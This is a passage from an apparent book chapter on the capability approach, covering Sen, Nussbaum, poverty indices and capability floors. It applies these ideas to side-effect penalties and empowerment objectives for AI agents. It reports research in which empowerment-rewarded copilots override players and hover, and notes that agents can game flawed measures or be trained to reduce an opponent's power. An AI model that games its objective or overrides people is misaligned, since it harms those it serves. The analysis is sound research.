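Sen built his objection to Rawls on a similar case. In "Equality of What?", printed in *The Tanner Lectures on Human Values*, he imagines a person with a disability who gets less satisfaction than other people from each extra bit of income. Utilitarians would give this person less money than others, because the money produces more satisfaction elsewhere. Rawls would give neither more nor less. People who want everyone to be equally satisfied would give more, unless a cheerful nature or religious faith already made the person as content as everyone else. Sen argues that if we still think this person has a claim to help, the claim must rest on what the person is able to do, which all these theories leave out. He called abilities such as moving about, getting enough nourishment and taking part in the life of the community "basic capabilities".

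Sen accused Rawls of "fetishism" for treating goods as an advantage in themselves and leaving out the relation between the goods and the person who has them. Rawls had argued that disabilities should be set aside because hard cases distract our moral judgement by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replied that leaving out hard cases for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He added that the problem goes well beyond hard cases, since people's needs vary with health, climate, location, working conditions and even body size. In his 1985 lectures, *The Standard of Living*, he describes someone who is richer and eats more than another person but is worse nourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease.

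A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or getting to work. A *conversion factor* is a feature of people or their surroundings that determines what they can do with a given good. The neighbour's eyesight, the distance to the station and local customs are all conversion factors. Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, recall Adam Smith's remark that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that a labourer in the Europe of Smith's day would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Appearing in public without shame is the same functioning in both societies, but it took more goods in Smith's.

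National figures also show that a higher income doesn't guarantee a longer life. In *The Concept of Development*, Sen (1988) reports that South Africa had an income per head of $2,340 and a life expectancy of 54 years in 1984, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years. The comparison is only limited evidence for the conversion argument, because average income doesn't show how the money is distributed, and Sen attributes part of the gap to unequal distribution.

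### From goods to a capability set

Sen set out the argument formally in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Basu and López-Calva give the steps:

1. A person has a bundle of goods, x.
2. The goods have characteristics, c(x). A car has a top speed and a number of seats, whoever owns it.
3. The person picks a way of using them, f, from the set F of ways that are open to this particular person. Conversion factors enter here.
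4. The result is a list of functionings, b = f(c(x)).

The *capability set* contains every b the person could achieve by choosing some f from F and some x from X, the set of bundles within their reach. Crooked Timber's *Functionings and capabilities* (2014) explains that in Sen's earliest work each person has one "capability", which is this whole set. Many later writers use "capabilities" for the separate things a person can do.

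The commute example uses three functionings: getting to work, dropping a child at school on the way and reading on the way. Everyone can also stay at home.

| | Now | After plan P | After plan Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Work with the school run; work with reading | Work with the school run | No change |
| Neighbour | Work with reading | Only staying at home | No change |

The two cars give the resident the same functionings, so they count as one entry in the set and plan Q removes nothing from it. The taxi driver in the town that licenses only blue taxis would also seem to lose nothing, unless the designer adds "earning a living" to the list of functionings. The licensing rule then acts as a conversion factor, because the driver can earn a living with a blue car but can use a red one only for transport.

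### Valuing the set as well as the life

*Sen on well-being* (2011) quotes Sen as writing that a measure of well-being can be reached "only through" a valuation function, which turns the list of functionings in a single life into a number. Valuing a whole capability set is harder, and Sen never settled how to do it. He thinks it reasonable to say that a person's standard of living falls somewhat when they lose the option of lives they did not choose, even though they go on living exactly as before.

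He suggests that we allow for this either by making well-being depend on both the chosen life and the set it came from, or by describing the functionings more finely, as when we call one hungry person fasting and another starving. Basu and López-Calva point out a difficulty with the finer description, which is that the ability to choose depends on the other functionings and can't be listed as a separate number alongside them. People also usually can't choose how much of that ability to have.

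Neither suggestion fixes how much the unchosen lives are worth. Kotaro Suzumura and Yongsheng Xu looked for an answer in 1999 by ranking pairs (x, A), meaning "choosing x from menu A". Basu and López-Calva discuss three of their axioms:

- Choosing x when y was the only alternative is as good as choosing x when z was.
- For every x, choosing it from the full menu is better than choosing it from some smaller one.
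- Adding the same new option to two menus keeps the order of the choices made from them.

Together the axioms imply that, for a given choice, a person is better off the more options they turned down. A train lover who takes the train would be as well off if the only alternative were hopping as if it were a good car. Basu and López-Calva object that the first axiom covers cases that can't arise by choice. Somebody who prefers z to x won't choose x when z is available, so such a pair can only describe a person whom somebody else has forced to take x. They suggest ranking only pairs in which x is the person's own best option, but don't work out what would follow.

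A capability set can be valued by the best life it contains. *Capabilities and Equality of Health I* (Keiding, 2005) studies when an ordering of capability sets can come from this rule. Under four axioms, it can do so only if functionings trade against one another at fixed rates, so that a gain in mobility is worth the same amount of nourishment to a starving person as to a well-fed one. Keiding regards such cases as exceptional and concludes that capabilities need a richer theory. The result depends mainly on an axiom that Keiding calls strong, under which equally good sets stay equally good after we mix them with other equally good sets in the same proportions. A designer who drops this axiom can still rank sets by their best life, but that ranking gives no value to the lives a person turned down.

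### Why Sen accepts partial rankings

Sen thought a measure could be useful even if it left some lives unranked. Once we have agreed which functionings matter, one life ranks above another if it is better in at least one of them and worse in none. This rule doesn't rank lives that gain in one functioning and lose in another. We can rank more of them by agreeing on a range of weights for the functionings, without choosing exact weights.

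Suppose a plan would make the neighbour's train twenty minutes faster but end the service at eight in the evening, so the neighbour could no longer visit friends after work. If everyone agrees that seeing friends matters between two and ten times as much as the twenty minutes, the plan is a loss at every weight in that range. If the range instead starts at half as much, the plan is a gain at some weights and a loss at others, so it is unranked. The agent can then show the neighbour both changes and ask whether they want the plan. This fits Sen's view that the separate components are often more informative than the total.

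Sen defended the gaps by asking why economists should prefer being "precisely wrong" to being "vaguely right". Working backwards from the World Bank's 1982 income figures, using its growth rates for 1960 to 1982, implied that India was far richer than China in 1960, which no account of the period supports. The separate facts were much clearer. China had a life expectancy of 67 against India's 55, and about twice India's literacy, but it also had a famine from 1959 to 1961 and gave its citizens less access to news.

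### Two recent models

Rohit Parikh, a logician, proposes a number for every capability set. In *A Model for the Capability Approach*, Parikh (2025) treats a capability as a function that takes a person from one state of the world to another. Capabilities combine, so someone who can walk to the bus stop and ride the bus can get to the shop. If v(i, w) is the value of world w to person i, and C is everything i can do, including combinations, the value of i's position is

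V(i, w) = the highest v(i, f(w)) for any f in C

In Parikh's example, Shiva and Jack have the same income, and both are drinking coffee at home and want to see a film a mile away. Their present situations have the same value, but V is higher for Jack, because Shiva has a disability and could get to the cinema only at a substantial cost. The value of a new bus line to a person is the amount by which it raises their V, which is small for somebody with a car.

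The model accounts well for a person's surroundings. If the construction agent fences off the footpath to the station, the neighbour can no longer combine walking with the train, and V falls even though the railway still runs. But V is indirect utility over the options this particular person can reach, so unchosen options add nothing to it. V may therefore stay the same when a person gains capabilities, although Parikh writes that it increases.

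V can also understate the neighbour's loss. Suppose the neighbour, who cannot drive but would have loved to, values the train at only 2 and staying at home at 0. Closing the railway then lowers the neighbour's V by 2 and the earlier train lover's by 7, even though the train lover can still drive to work and the neighbour has lost the only way to get there.

Fayard and colleagues do give value to options that a person would not choose. Each option is a list of scores on several functionings. After discarding duplicates and dominated options, they take every combination of scores that some remaining option matches or exceeds, and add up φ(v) over that region. Here v is the combination's value to the person, and φ reflects how the person regards freedom. The more steeply φ rises, the more the best options count relative to modest ones.

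Suppose the car scores 8 for convenience and 6 for rest, the train scores 6 and 8, v is the sum of the two scores and φ(v) = v. The resident's set is then worth 456. Closing the railway lowers that value by 120 and lowers the neighbour's from 336 to 0. Disabling the blue car changes neither value. These results are much closer to what most people would think than those of Parikh's measure, under which the resident would lose nothing in either case, since the car and the train have equal value.

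The choice of φ makes a large difference, as their own example of three sets shows:

| φ(v) | One option: (10, 3) | Eight options from (1, 8) to (8, 1) | Two options: (2, 10) and (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| √v | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.6 |
| v | 195 | 204 | 210 |
| v² | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 |

Each set ranks first under one of the three functions. Fayard and colleagues leave finding a person's φ to future work. Their measure also requires the person's v, which an agent doesn't have if it doesn't know people's goals. The rule about duplicates depends on a complete list of functionings. If the list omits "earning a living", the taxi driver's blue car counts as redundant. The measure can also be slow to compute, because their general method goes through every combination of the remaining options. With 30 options, that means more than a billion integrals, although they have a fast method for two functionings.

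### The case for measuring resources

The philosopher Thomas Pogge defends measuring resources in "Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?" (2002). He argues that people who measure resources can still insist that institutions serve the full range of human needs, for instance by providing transport for those who can't drive. The neighbour's complaint would then be about a missing resource, the railway. He also objects that a society that compensates people for their natural endowments must publicly rank those endowments, and so tell some citizens that theirs are inferior.

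Ronald Dworkin made a different case for resources in 1981. He counted people's physical powers among their resources but held them responsible for their own plans of life. Basu and López-Calva present this as a way to avoid a paternalistic bias in the capability approach, which arises because somebody has to decide which functionings matter.

The disagreement narrows considerably in the neighbour's case. A designer who measures resources could add 5,000 a year for taxis to replace a daily train journey, and the neighbour could get to work again. But the designer would get that figure by working out what the neighbour cannot do. If eyesight and accessible railways both count as resources, the list of resources contains most of the information in a capability set.

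Pogge's worry about ranking people is serious for a state that hands out compensation, but less serious for a side-effect penalty. The penalty compares what the neighbour can do before and after the agent acts, so nobody has to decide whether the neighbour's life is better or worse than the resident's.

Sen's approach also has an index problem. He admitted in "Equality of What?" that weighing basic capabilities against one another is like weighing primary goods, and that the weights depend on the culture. In *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, Clark asked ordinary South Africans what makes a good life and found that their answers overlapped with resources and with happiness. Clark still prefers the capability framework but thinks the boundaries between capabilities, resources and happiness are less firm than Sen implies.

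Capabilities are also harder to observe than goods. According to *The Measurement of Capabilities* (2008), researchers at first doubted they could go much beyond the indicators in the United Nations' Human Development Index, but they have since tried in a number of quantitative studies. Many studies measure what people actually achieve instead, which is easier to record than what they could have achieved.

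### What a penalty would have to know

That substitute would fail the neighbour. The neighbour and a train lover with perfect eyesight both take the train every day, so an agent that watches them sees the same behaviour and will give the same penalty for stranding the neighbour as for inconveniencing the train lover. Basu and López-Calva describe a similar pair of cases. At a party with a hundred people and ten chairs, one chair stays empty all evening because most guests like to stand, and any guest is free to sit. In a train compartment with a hundred passengers and ten seats, one seat stays empty because everyone is too polite to take it, though many would like to, so it would be wrong to say that every passenger is free to sit.

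The agent therefore needs a model of what each person can do and of their surroundings. It can't rely on its own abilities as a guide, since it may be able to reopen the railway whenever it likes. The model must also cover indirect effects. Basu and López-Calva describe the economist Anthony Atkinson's model of the only firm selling bicycles, which let workers earn more in the next village. Suppose a bicycle raises earnings by half, earnings without one are spread evenly from 100 to 200, and each bicycle costs 40 to make. The firm makes the most profit by charging 70, and workers who earn less than 140 go without. If the highest earnings rise to 300, with earnings still spread evenly, the most profitable price rises to 95 and the cut-off to 190. A worker earning 150 can no longer afford a bicycle, although neither the worker nor the bicycle has changed. An agent that brings highly paid engineers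 into a town could have the same effect without directly removing any options.

Collecting such information about individuals is intrusive. The neighbour may not want a construction company to know about their eyesight. A designer could instead list ability profiles, such as "can't drive", "uses a wheelchair" and "can't read signs", and have the agent work out what a person with each profile could still do. This needs local maps and timetables but no medical records. However, the agent would protect only the kinds of people the designer thought of.

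Averaging over the profiles would undo most of the benefit. With the earlier weights of 0.6 on the car lover's taste and 0.4 on the train lover's, and with staying at home worth 0, the loss from closing the railway is 2.8 for someone who can drive and 5.2 for someone who can't. If one person in fifty can't drive, the average loss is 2.85, barely above the 2.8 it would be if everyone could. Relative reachability hides the difference even without averaging over people. If it uses what each person can reach among the three vehicles, the penalty for closing the railway is 1/3 for both the resident and the neighbour, although the neighbour loses their only way to work.

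## Should some capabilities have a floor that a penalty cannot trade away?

Suppose closing the railway earns the construction agent 5 points, and β, the weight of its penalty, is 10. The loss is 1/3 under relative reachability, so the penalty is 3.3 points. The agent gains more than it loses, so it closes the line, and the neighbour who can't drive can no longer get to work. A *floor*, a minimum level of a capability that nobody may trade against other gains, would prevent this. Martha Nussbaum, the philosopher who did most to develop the capability approach alongside Sen, argues that justice requires such floors.

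### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she describes her work as a "minimum threshold conception of justice". A society that leaves anyone below the threshold on any of ten capabilities is not even minimally just. The ten are:

- **life:** living a life of normal length
- **bodily health:** including enough food and adequate shelter
- **bodily integrity:** moving freely from place to place, safe from violence, with choice over sex and having children
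- **senses, imagination and thought:** using them with the help of an education and with freedom of expression
- **emotions:** forming attachments without constant fear
- **practical reason:** forming an idea of a good life and planning for it
- **affiliation:** living with others, as somebody whose dignity equals theirs
- **other species:** living with concern for animals and nature
- **play:** laughing and enjoying recreation
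- **control over one's environment:** taking part in politics, owning property and seeking work on equal terms with others

Each capability combines the abilities a person has developed with what their surroundings allow. A trained accountant who has no way to reach an office has the skill but not the capability. Governments must make each capability available, but people may choose not to use it, so somebody who fasts for religious reasons hasn't fallen below the floor for health.

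Nussbaum says that leaving a person below the threshold for one capability wrongs them, however well they do on the other nine, though she acknowledges that societies sometimes have to do it. *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000) separates the "obvious question" of what to do from the "tragic question" of whether any available choice is free of serious wrongdoing. Using cost-benefit analysis to pick the best plan answers only the obvious question. Asking the tragic question draws attention to what the people who lose out still deserve, and to how a society could avoid such choices. Her example is poor parents in India who keep their children out of school because they need the children's earnings. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a midday meal that more than made up for the lost wages, so parents no longer had to choose between income and schooling.

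Nussbaum's theory covers only the minimum. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she declines to assess people's overall quality of life, even to compare societies, because citizens disagree about what is valuable. If the resident has two cars and a train and loses the train, the loss may not count as a wrong under Nussbaum's theory.

### Who should write the list?

Sen has never adopted Nussbaum's list or drawn up a rival one. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, he accepts that people need lists for particular purposes, such as measuring poverty, but objects to theorists fixing one list for every society without public discussion. He points out that when India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary education and basic health. A list fixed then would have left out internet access, which has since also become important to Indians.

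Nussbaum thinks this leaves too much open. Some freedoms are bad, such as a factory's freedom to pollute, and a theory of justice has to separate them from the ones that matter. She also doubts that asking people is enough, because unjust conditions shape what they ask for. She calls her list open to revision and leaves each nation to decide exactly where to set its thresholds.

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns looked for a middle way in 2003 by proposing criteria for the process instead of a list. Whoever draws up a list should:

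- state it openly, so that others can debate it
- explain and defend the method that produced it
- pitch it at a level of detail that suits its purpose
- write an ideal list first, and only then one limited by the available data or by politics
- include every important capability, without listing any that another already covers

The two-stage rule would help a designer of the construction agent. If the ideal list includes "can get to work" and the working list has only "lives near a bus stop", anyone comparing the lists can see that the agent doesn't check whether a person can get to work.

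Researchers on technology design have had the same argument. Jacobs (2020), in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, chooses Nussbaum over Sen because a method that only collects people's values can't show whether they ought to hold those values, or justify a trade-off between them. Jacobs adds that such a method lets designers pass off their own opinions as the result of consultation. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* sides with Sen, calling Nussbaum's list expert-led and over-specified, with little room for public discussion. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, draw on both Nussbaum and Sen for a "Human Impact Scorecard" for AI systems. They start from broad categories such as bodily health and freedom of affiliation, then select those that fit the purpose of the field where the system will work.

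Selecting capabilities by purpose can miss side effects, because these fall outside the purpose by definition. A scorecard for a construction project might cover workers' safety and leave out a commuter who can't drive. A fixed list makes a designer at least consider each heading. Public discussion is better suited to deciding how to apply the list, since neighbours know better than philosophers which local journeys matter. *The Case for a Foundational Capability of Participation* (Siddle, 2025) proposes a two-tier list with participation as the foundational capability, partly to reconcile Sen's vagueness with Nussbaum's prescriptiveness.

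### How poverty researchers set cutoffs

Governments already measure floors like these. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster, whose freedom rankings appeared in earlier chapters, developed a counting method that the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, or OPHI, uses to measure poverty. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index applies it to ten indicators. According to UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index*, published by the United Nations Development Programme, the cutoffs include these:

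| Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | any child, or any adult under 70, is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Years of schooling | nobody old enough has completed six years of school | 1/6 |
| School attendance | a child is out of school before the age for completing class eight | 1/6 |
| Drinking water | safe water is missing or at least a 30-minute round trip away | 1/18 |
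| Electricity | it has none | 1/18 |

Child mortality also has a weight of 1/6. Cooking fuel, sanitation, housing and assets have 1/18 each, so the ten weights add up to 1.

The method then adds up the weights of a household's deprivations to get its score, and counts its members as poor if the score is at least 1/3. A household with an undernourished member and a child out of school scores 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, so it is poor. A household that has enough food and schooling but lacks all six basics, each with a weight of 1/18, also scores 1/3. A household whose only deprivation is an undernourished member scores 1/6 and isn't poor.

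If each of Nussbaum's thresholds is an entitlement, falling below even one is a wrong, so her view would require lowering the cutoff on the total deprivation score to 1/18, the smallest weight. In the index, extra schooling can't make up for a missing meal, so each indicator is a floor, but a person counts as poor only when their weighted shortfalls add up to the current, much higher cutoff.

The index is the share of people who are poor multiplied by their average score. Suppose four households of equal size score 1/2, 1/3, 5/18 and 0. Half the people are poor and their average score is 5/12, so the index is 5/24, or about 0.21. If the worst-off household loses its electricity, the share of poor people stays the same but the index rises to about 0.22, so losses below the floor still affect it. If the household with no deprivations loses its electricity instead, the index doesn't change.

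In the October 2026 update, 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries (18.9%) were poor by this measure, and more than half of them were children. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 51.4% of people were poor. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that the total was 51.5 million higher than in the previous update, like for like. Newer population estimates for the 95 countries without new surveys account for 15.8 million of that increase. Even so, 33 of the 89 countries with data over time have halved their index in fewer than 15 years.

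Surveyors can check these cutoffs, but like many capability studies, they mostly record achievements. They also apply to whole households, so a woman who never went to school does not count as deprived in years of schooling if her husband completed six years. An agent using similar cutoffs would need to check each person separately. Otherwise, it would treat the neighbour as able to travel because somebody else in the house can drive.

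### A price or a limit

In the railway example, a designer's first response might be to raise β. Suppose disabling the blue car earns the agent 2 points. The loss is 1/3 here too, so the agent's choices depend on β as follows:

| β | Penalty for either plan | Closes the railway for 5 points | Disables the blue car for 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| 10 | 3.3 | yes | no |
| 20 | 6.7 | no | no |

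No value of β makes the agent reject the railway plan but accept the harmless one. Weights such as 4 for "by rail" and 1 for a car's colour would give the two plans different penalties, but a large enough reward would still exceed the penalty for losing the railway. If losing the railway and losing the blue car each count as a loss of 1/3, β has to be above 15 to protect the railway from a reward of 5, and above 150 to protect it from a reward of 50. At 150, the agent would also pass up a gain of 49 to keep the blue car.

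A floor sets a limit instead of a price:

choose the plan with the highest r − β · d, subject to Cᵢ ≥ θᵢ for every person i

Here Cᵢ is the level of a capability that person i can still reach, and θᵢ is that person's floor. Suppose Cᵢ is the number of ways person i can get to work, and θᵢ is 1. Closing the railway leaves the resident with two ways, counting each car as one, but removes the neighbour's only one, so the agent can't do it for any reward. Disabling the blue car takes nobody below their floor, and β can stay low enough to allow it. The agent doesn't need to know where the neighbour wants to work or whether they like trains.

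Reinforcement learning researchers call a problem of this kind a constrained Markov decision process. A common solution adjusts the weight on the constraint during training, raising it while the agent breaks the constraint and lowering it when the agent satisfies the constraint by a margin. The designer sets the floor, and the training procedure finds the weight that enforces it. But the agent may break the floor many times while the weight is still rising, so this training should take place in a simulator. The usual version also limits only an average. A rule that the neighbour must have transport on 99% of days would allow the agent to strand them three or four times a year.

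### London and Heidari's two conditions

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, give a detailed formal account of floors for AI systems. They start from Sen's capability set, the set of lives a person could lead, and make it depend also on the society's infrastructure and social norms. They rate each life on a list of basic capabilities, such as Nussbaum's ten, and set a minimum for each capability. A person's *real freedom* is the set of available lives that meet every minimum.

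Their first condition requires that a person who has some real freedom before an interaction with an AI system still has some afterwards. At least one life that meets every minimum must remain available to them.

This is stricter than it may look, because a single life has to meet all the minimums together. Suppose the railway closes and the neighbour can either move to the city, keeping the job but losing touch with everyone they know, or stay at home, keeping their friends but losing the job. Checking one capability at a time would reveal no problem, since work and company are each still available. But no single life includes both, so if both minimums matter, the neighbour's real freedom is empty and the plan is impermissible.

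The other condition protects people's own life plans. London and Heidari rate each life on several personal goals and don't combine the ratings into one number. A life is *maximal* if no available life is at least as good on every goal and better on one. For every life that was maximal before the interaction, the person must still have an available life afterward that is at least as good on every goal.

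Suppose the resident cares about career and family, and their three possible lives rate (8, 3), (5, 6) and (4, 5) on those goals. An agent may remove the last, because (5, 6) is better on both. If it removes (5, 6), it has to leave a life at least as good on both goals, such as (6, 6). A life rated (9, 5) isn't enough, because the gain in career doesn't make up for the loss in family life. This is equivalent to Foster's rule for comparing menus when the list of preferences consists of all those that never count doing better on a goal as a loss. The rule applies above the floor as well as below it, but an agent has to know the person's goals to check it.

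London and Heidari use these sets to separate real help from trivial help. A voice-controlled speaker that plays music adds something to the lives a person could lead, but for most people it doesn't expand their real freedom or improve their life plans. They also use the sets to define several wrongs. A *coercive* system threatens to remove options, as when a job site demands private data from people who have no other way to find work. A *deceptive* system hides or misrepresents options. *Unjustified paternalism* overrides people for their own supposed good, and *exploitation* overrides them for somebody else's profit. Most of these wrongs violate the life-plan condition, and serious cases violate the floor too. An exploitative offer can add an option that a person freely accepts and still violate the floor for affiliation, because Nussbaum's minimum there requires others to treat the person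 as an equal.

In their account, overriding somebody is justified only in cases like that of a man so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto the wrong train and a friend pulls him off. The friend knows where he wants to go and that he has made a mistake, has no time to tell him, and does him little harm. An agent that doesn't know people's goals fails to meet the first of these conditions, so it can't justify breaking a floor by claiming to know what is best for someone.

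An expert told Jenkins and Nericcio that if developers had reliable numbers for moral concerns, they could write a function to minimise or maximise them. London and Heidari object that a single utility function assumes that every part of a life fits on one scale and that trading any part for another is never wrong in itself. Some followers of Kant think that certain interests should never be traded away.

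London and Heidari's framework is conceptual, and they ran no experiments. They don't currently intend anyone to automate its conditions, because they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties. A designer who makes the floor a constraint on an agent goes further than they recommend, and the difficulties below are some of the reasons to be careful.

### When no plan meets every floor

Suppose engineers find that the railway bridge is unsafe. Keeping it open puts passengers' lives at risk, and closing it strands the neighbour. If the passengers' safety and the neighbour's ability to travel both have floors, no plan is allowed, and a program searching for one returns nothing.

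The designer needs a rule for cases where floors conflict. Minimising the total shortfall turns the floors back into a penalty. Putting life strictly first lets the tiniest risk of death outweigh any number of stranded commuters. Doing nothing leaves the bridge open. Stopping to ask a person is safer if there is time. As Kerala did, the agent can also look for a plan that removes the conflict, for example by running a bus before it closes the line. If no such plan exists, Nussbaum's tragic question implies that the agent should report whose floor it broke, so that somebody can put things right.

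Conflicts are especially likely where people start out below the floor, as 1.2 billion people do on the poverty index. If the rule is that everyone must have a way to travel, and a nearby village has none, an agent that can't build a road breaks the rule whatever it does. London and Heidari's first condition doesn't apply to people with no real freedom to begin with. For them, they suggest a minimal duty not to reduce access to basic capabilities any further. As a constraint, this is

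Cᵢ ≥ the smaller of θᵢ and Cᵢ in the baseline

If the baseline is what would happen without the agent, doing nothing always satisfies this rule, so at least one plan is always permitted. But the rule forbids the agent to close the unsafe bridge today, because the neighbour could still have used it today. It also permits the agent to ignore a person it could easily help.

### How much risk breaks a floor?

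A floor that forbade even the smallest risk would resemble Rawls's strict priority for liberty and would stop almost all building work, so the designer has to accept some risk, perhaps one in a thousand.

The limit has to cover the whole project. If the agent takes a thousand actions, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of stranding the neighbour, the chance that at least one does is 63%. A limit for each person is also different from a limit for the town. If a thousand residents each face a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing their transport, on average one of them will lose it.

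Choosing the risk limit brings back some of the trading that floors were meant to exclude. A designer who accepts a risk of one in a thousand, because one in ten thousand would double the cost of the project, has implicitly put a price on the neighbour's journey to work. A floor still differs from a penalty, since no reward can make up for a risk above the limit. But people who support floors because they think some things have no price can't rely on them to keep prices out of decisions whose outcomes are uncertain.

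The agent's predictions may also be wrong in favour of its plan. If its map still shows a bus that stopped running last year, closing the railway will seem to meet the floor. An agent that searches through many plans is more likely to find one that passes only because of such an error. If ten profitable plans would each strand the neighbour, and the agent's model independently passes each one by mistake 5% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. Asking the neighbour which services they could use would reveal the missing bus, and would cost little compared with a railway.

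### Who sets the levels?

A floor of "some way to travel" could be met by a bus that takes three hours, or a taxi that costs a day's wages. A usable floor needs a maximum time and cost, and the hours when the service must run. The poverty index uses a similar limit for water, a 30-minute round trip.

Nussbaum leaves the exact threshold levels to each country. London and Heidari want a universal minimum that doesn't depend on a person's society or wealth. They adjust it only for personal characteristics, to allow for disabilities so profound that a person could never reach the usual level. That exception would be dangerous if an agent applied it, because the agent could decide that somebody who can't see well needs less mobility, and close the railway. Nussbaum's use of the same thresholds for disabled citizens is safer, because a shortfall then becomes a reason to provide more.

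The construction company shouldn't set the floor either, since it profits from a low one. A town council could set it in public before the work starts, and the agent should not be able to change it.

### Losses above the floor

A floor works much like a censored count, which stops rising once a person has enough options. If a resident has a car, a train, a bus and a bicycle, the agent can take away any three without breaking a floor of one option. London and Heidari accept this in their first condition, which protects a social minimum. They think reducing a person's real freedom may be permissible if the person stays above every threshold and gets some benefit in return. They rely on the life-plan condition to catch the other losses, but an agent that doesn't know people's goals can't check that condition.

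A side-effect penalty can do part of that job. The agent is penalised for every loss and must also respect the floor. If everyone in the town could drive, closing the railway wouldn't break the floor but would still carry a penalty of 3.3 points, so the agent would close it for a reward of 5 but not for a reward of 3. With the neighbour in town, the agent wouldn't close it for either reward. A designer could also replace the hard limit with a penalty that rises steeply as a person gets down to their last option, though a large enough reward could still outweigh it.

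Several agents acting at once can also easily break a floor. Suppose the neighbour can use both the train and a bus. One company's agent closes the railway after checking that the bus still runs, while another company's agent cancels the bus after checking that the train still runs. Each check was correct when the agent made it, but the neighbour now has no way to get to work. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record of the options each person has left, and each agent must reserve the option it is relying on before it acts.

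## What happens when an AI protects a measure of human power?

An agent that respects every floor and is penalised for every loss still has no reason to help the neighbour who can't drive when a fallen tree blocks the path to the bus stop. A designer can go further and reward the agent for increasing people's ability to reach their goals. The reward then counts gains as well as losses and needs no baseline. This is riskier, because a heavily penalised agent tends to do nothing, while an agent that maximises a measure of human power keeps looking for ways to raise it, including ways that exploit the measure's flaws.

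### Power in bits

Most of this work starts from *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. They treat the world as a communication channel, with a person's actions going in and a later state of the world coming out. Empowerment is the most information that the actions could carry about that state:

E(s) = max I(A; S′) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

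A is the person's next few actions, starting from state s, and S′ is the state that follows. H measures uncertainty in bits, and the maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. The first term is our uncertainty about the outcome before we know what the person does, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know. In 2017 Christoph Salge and Polani proposed human empowerment as a replacement for the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction.

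When chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. The resident can take either car, take the train or stay at home, and so has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Closing the railway leaves three outcomes, or 1.58 bits, and so does disabling the blue car. Under plan P, the neighbour goes from two outcomes to one, or from 1 bit to none. Empowerment therefore falls more for the neighbour than for the resident, but losing the train still lowers it by the same amount as losing a second colour of car.

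Empowerment also doesn't measure how reliable the outcomes are. Suppose one person has two buttons that each produce a certain result. Another has two buttons that each toss a coin between two results, with four different results in total. The second person's outcome is uncertain by 2 bits before they press a button and by 1 bit afterwards. The difference is 1 bit, so both people have the same empowerment.

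### Agents trained to raise it

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to test the idea with real users. It adds the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to the agent's ordinary reward. In its opening example, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person, and two lead to the same place, so the robot needs to open only two.

They compared this with goal inference, in which the agent guesses what the person wants, in a gridworld where heavy blocks surround a simulated person and only the agent can move them. In 100 trials with the person in the centre, goal inference always succeeded when one of its two candidate goals was right, and the person took 2.6 steps on average. It succeeded 55% of the time when the true goal was missing from the list, and 50% when every square was a candidate. The agent sometimes pushed a block onto the true goal, and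 the person then waited beside it, which gave the agent no further evidence. The empowerment agent succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps.

Exact empowerment is slow to compute, so in their study with people Du and colleagues instead simulated random actions and measured the variance of the resulting states. This measure has the same fault as ranking menus by their range. If a person can stop at any whole kilometre from 0 to 10 along a road, with each equally likely, the variance is 10. An agent could raise it to 25 by blocking every stop except the two ends.

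The stand-in worked well in the video game Lunar Lander, in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site. Twenty people each played 50 rounds with two automatic copilots that could not see the site. They landed 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that was also rewarded for variance, because the second copilot kept the craft steady. But when the weight on variance was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go anywhere and landing always reduces the measure.

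Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use *effective empowerment*, the information about future states carried by the actions a person actually takes, rather than the best they could take. They train one network to predict future states from the current state and both parties' actions, and another to do so without the person's action. Both networks are trained by *contrastive* learning, in which they learn to distinguish the state that followed from states that followed at other times. The difference between their predictions shows how much the person's action mattered, and the agent receives it as reward.

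In gridworlds with more than two blocks, the variance method did worse than random movement, and the contrastive method did much better. The same happened in Overcooked, a cooking game in which the agent helped a program trained to imitate human players:

| Kitchen | Contrastive method | Inferring the person's reward | Variance method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
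| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees the person a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, which is similar to the assumption of equally likely orderings that reduced Arrow's measure to counting.

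Using people's actual behaviour has the drawback that the measure can rise when the resident loses an option. A resident who takes the train every day is perfectly predictable, so their choice carries 0 bits, even if they own two cars. If the railway closes and they start switching unpredictably between the cars, the measure rises to 1 bit.

The method's developers also point out that having a child leaves a couple with fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to discourage them from having one for that reason. They warn that anyone could reverse the objective's sign and train an agent to reduce an opponent's power.

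### Counting the goals a person could attain

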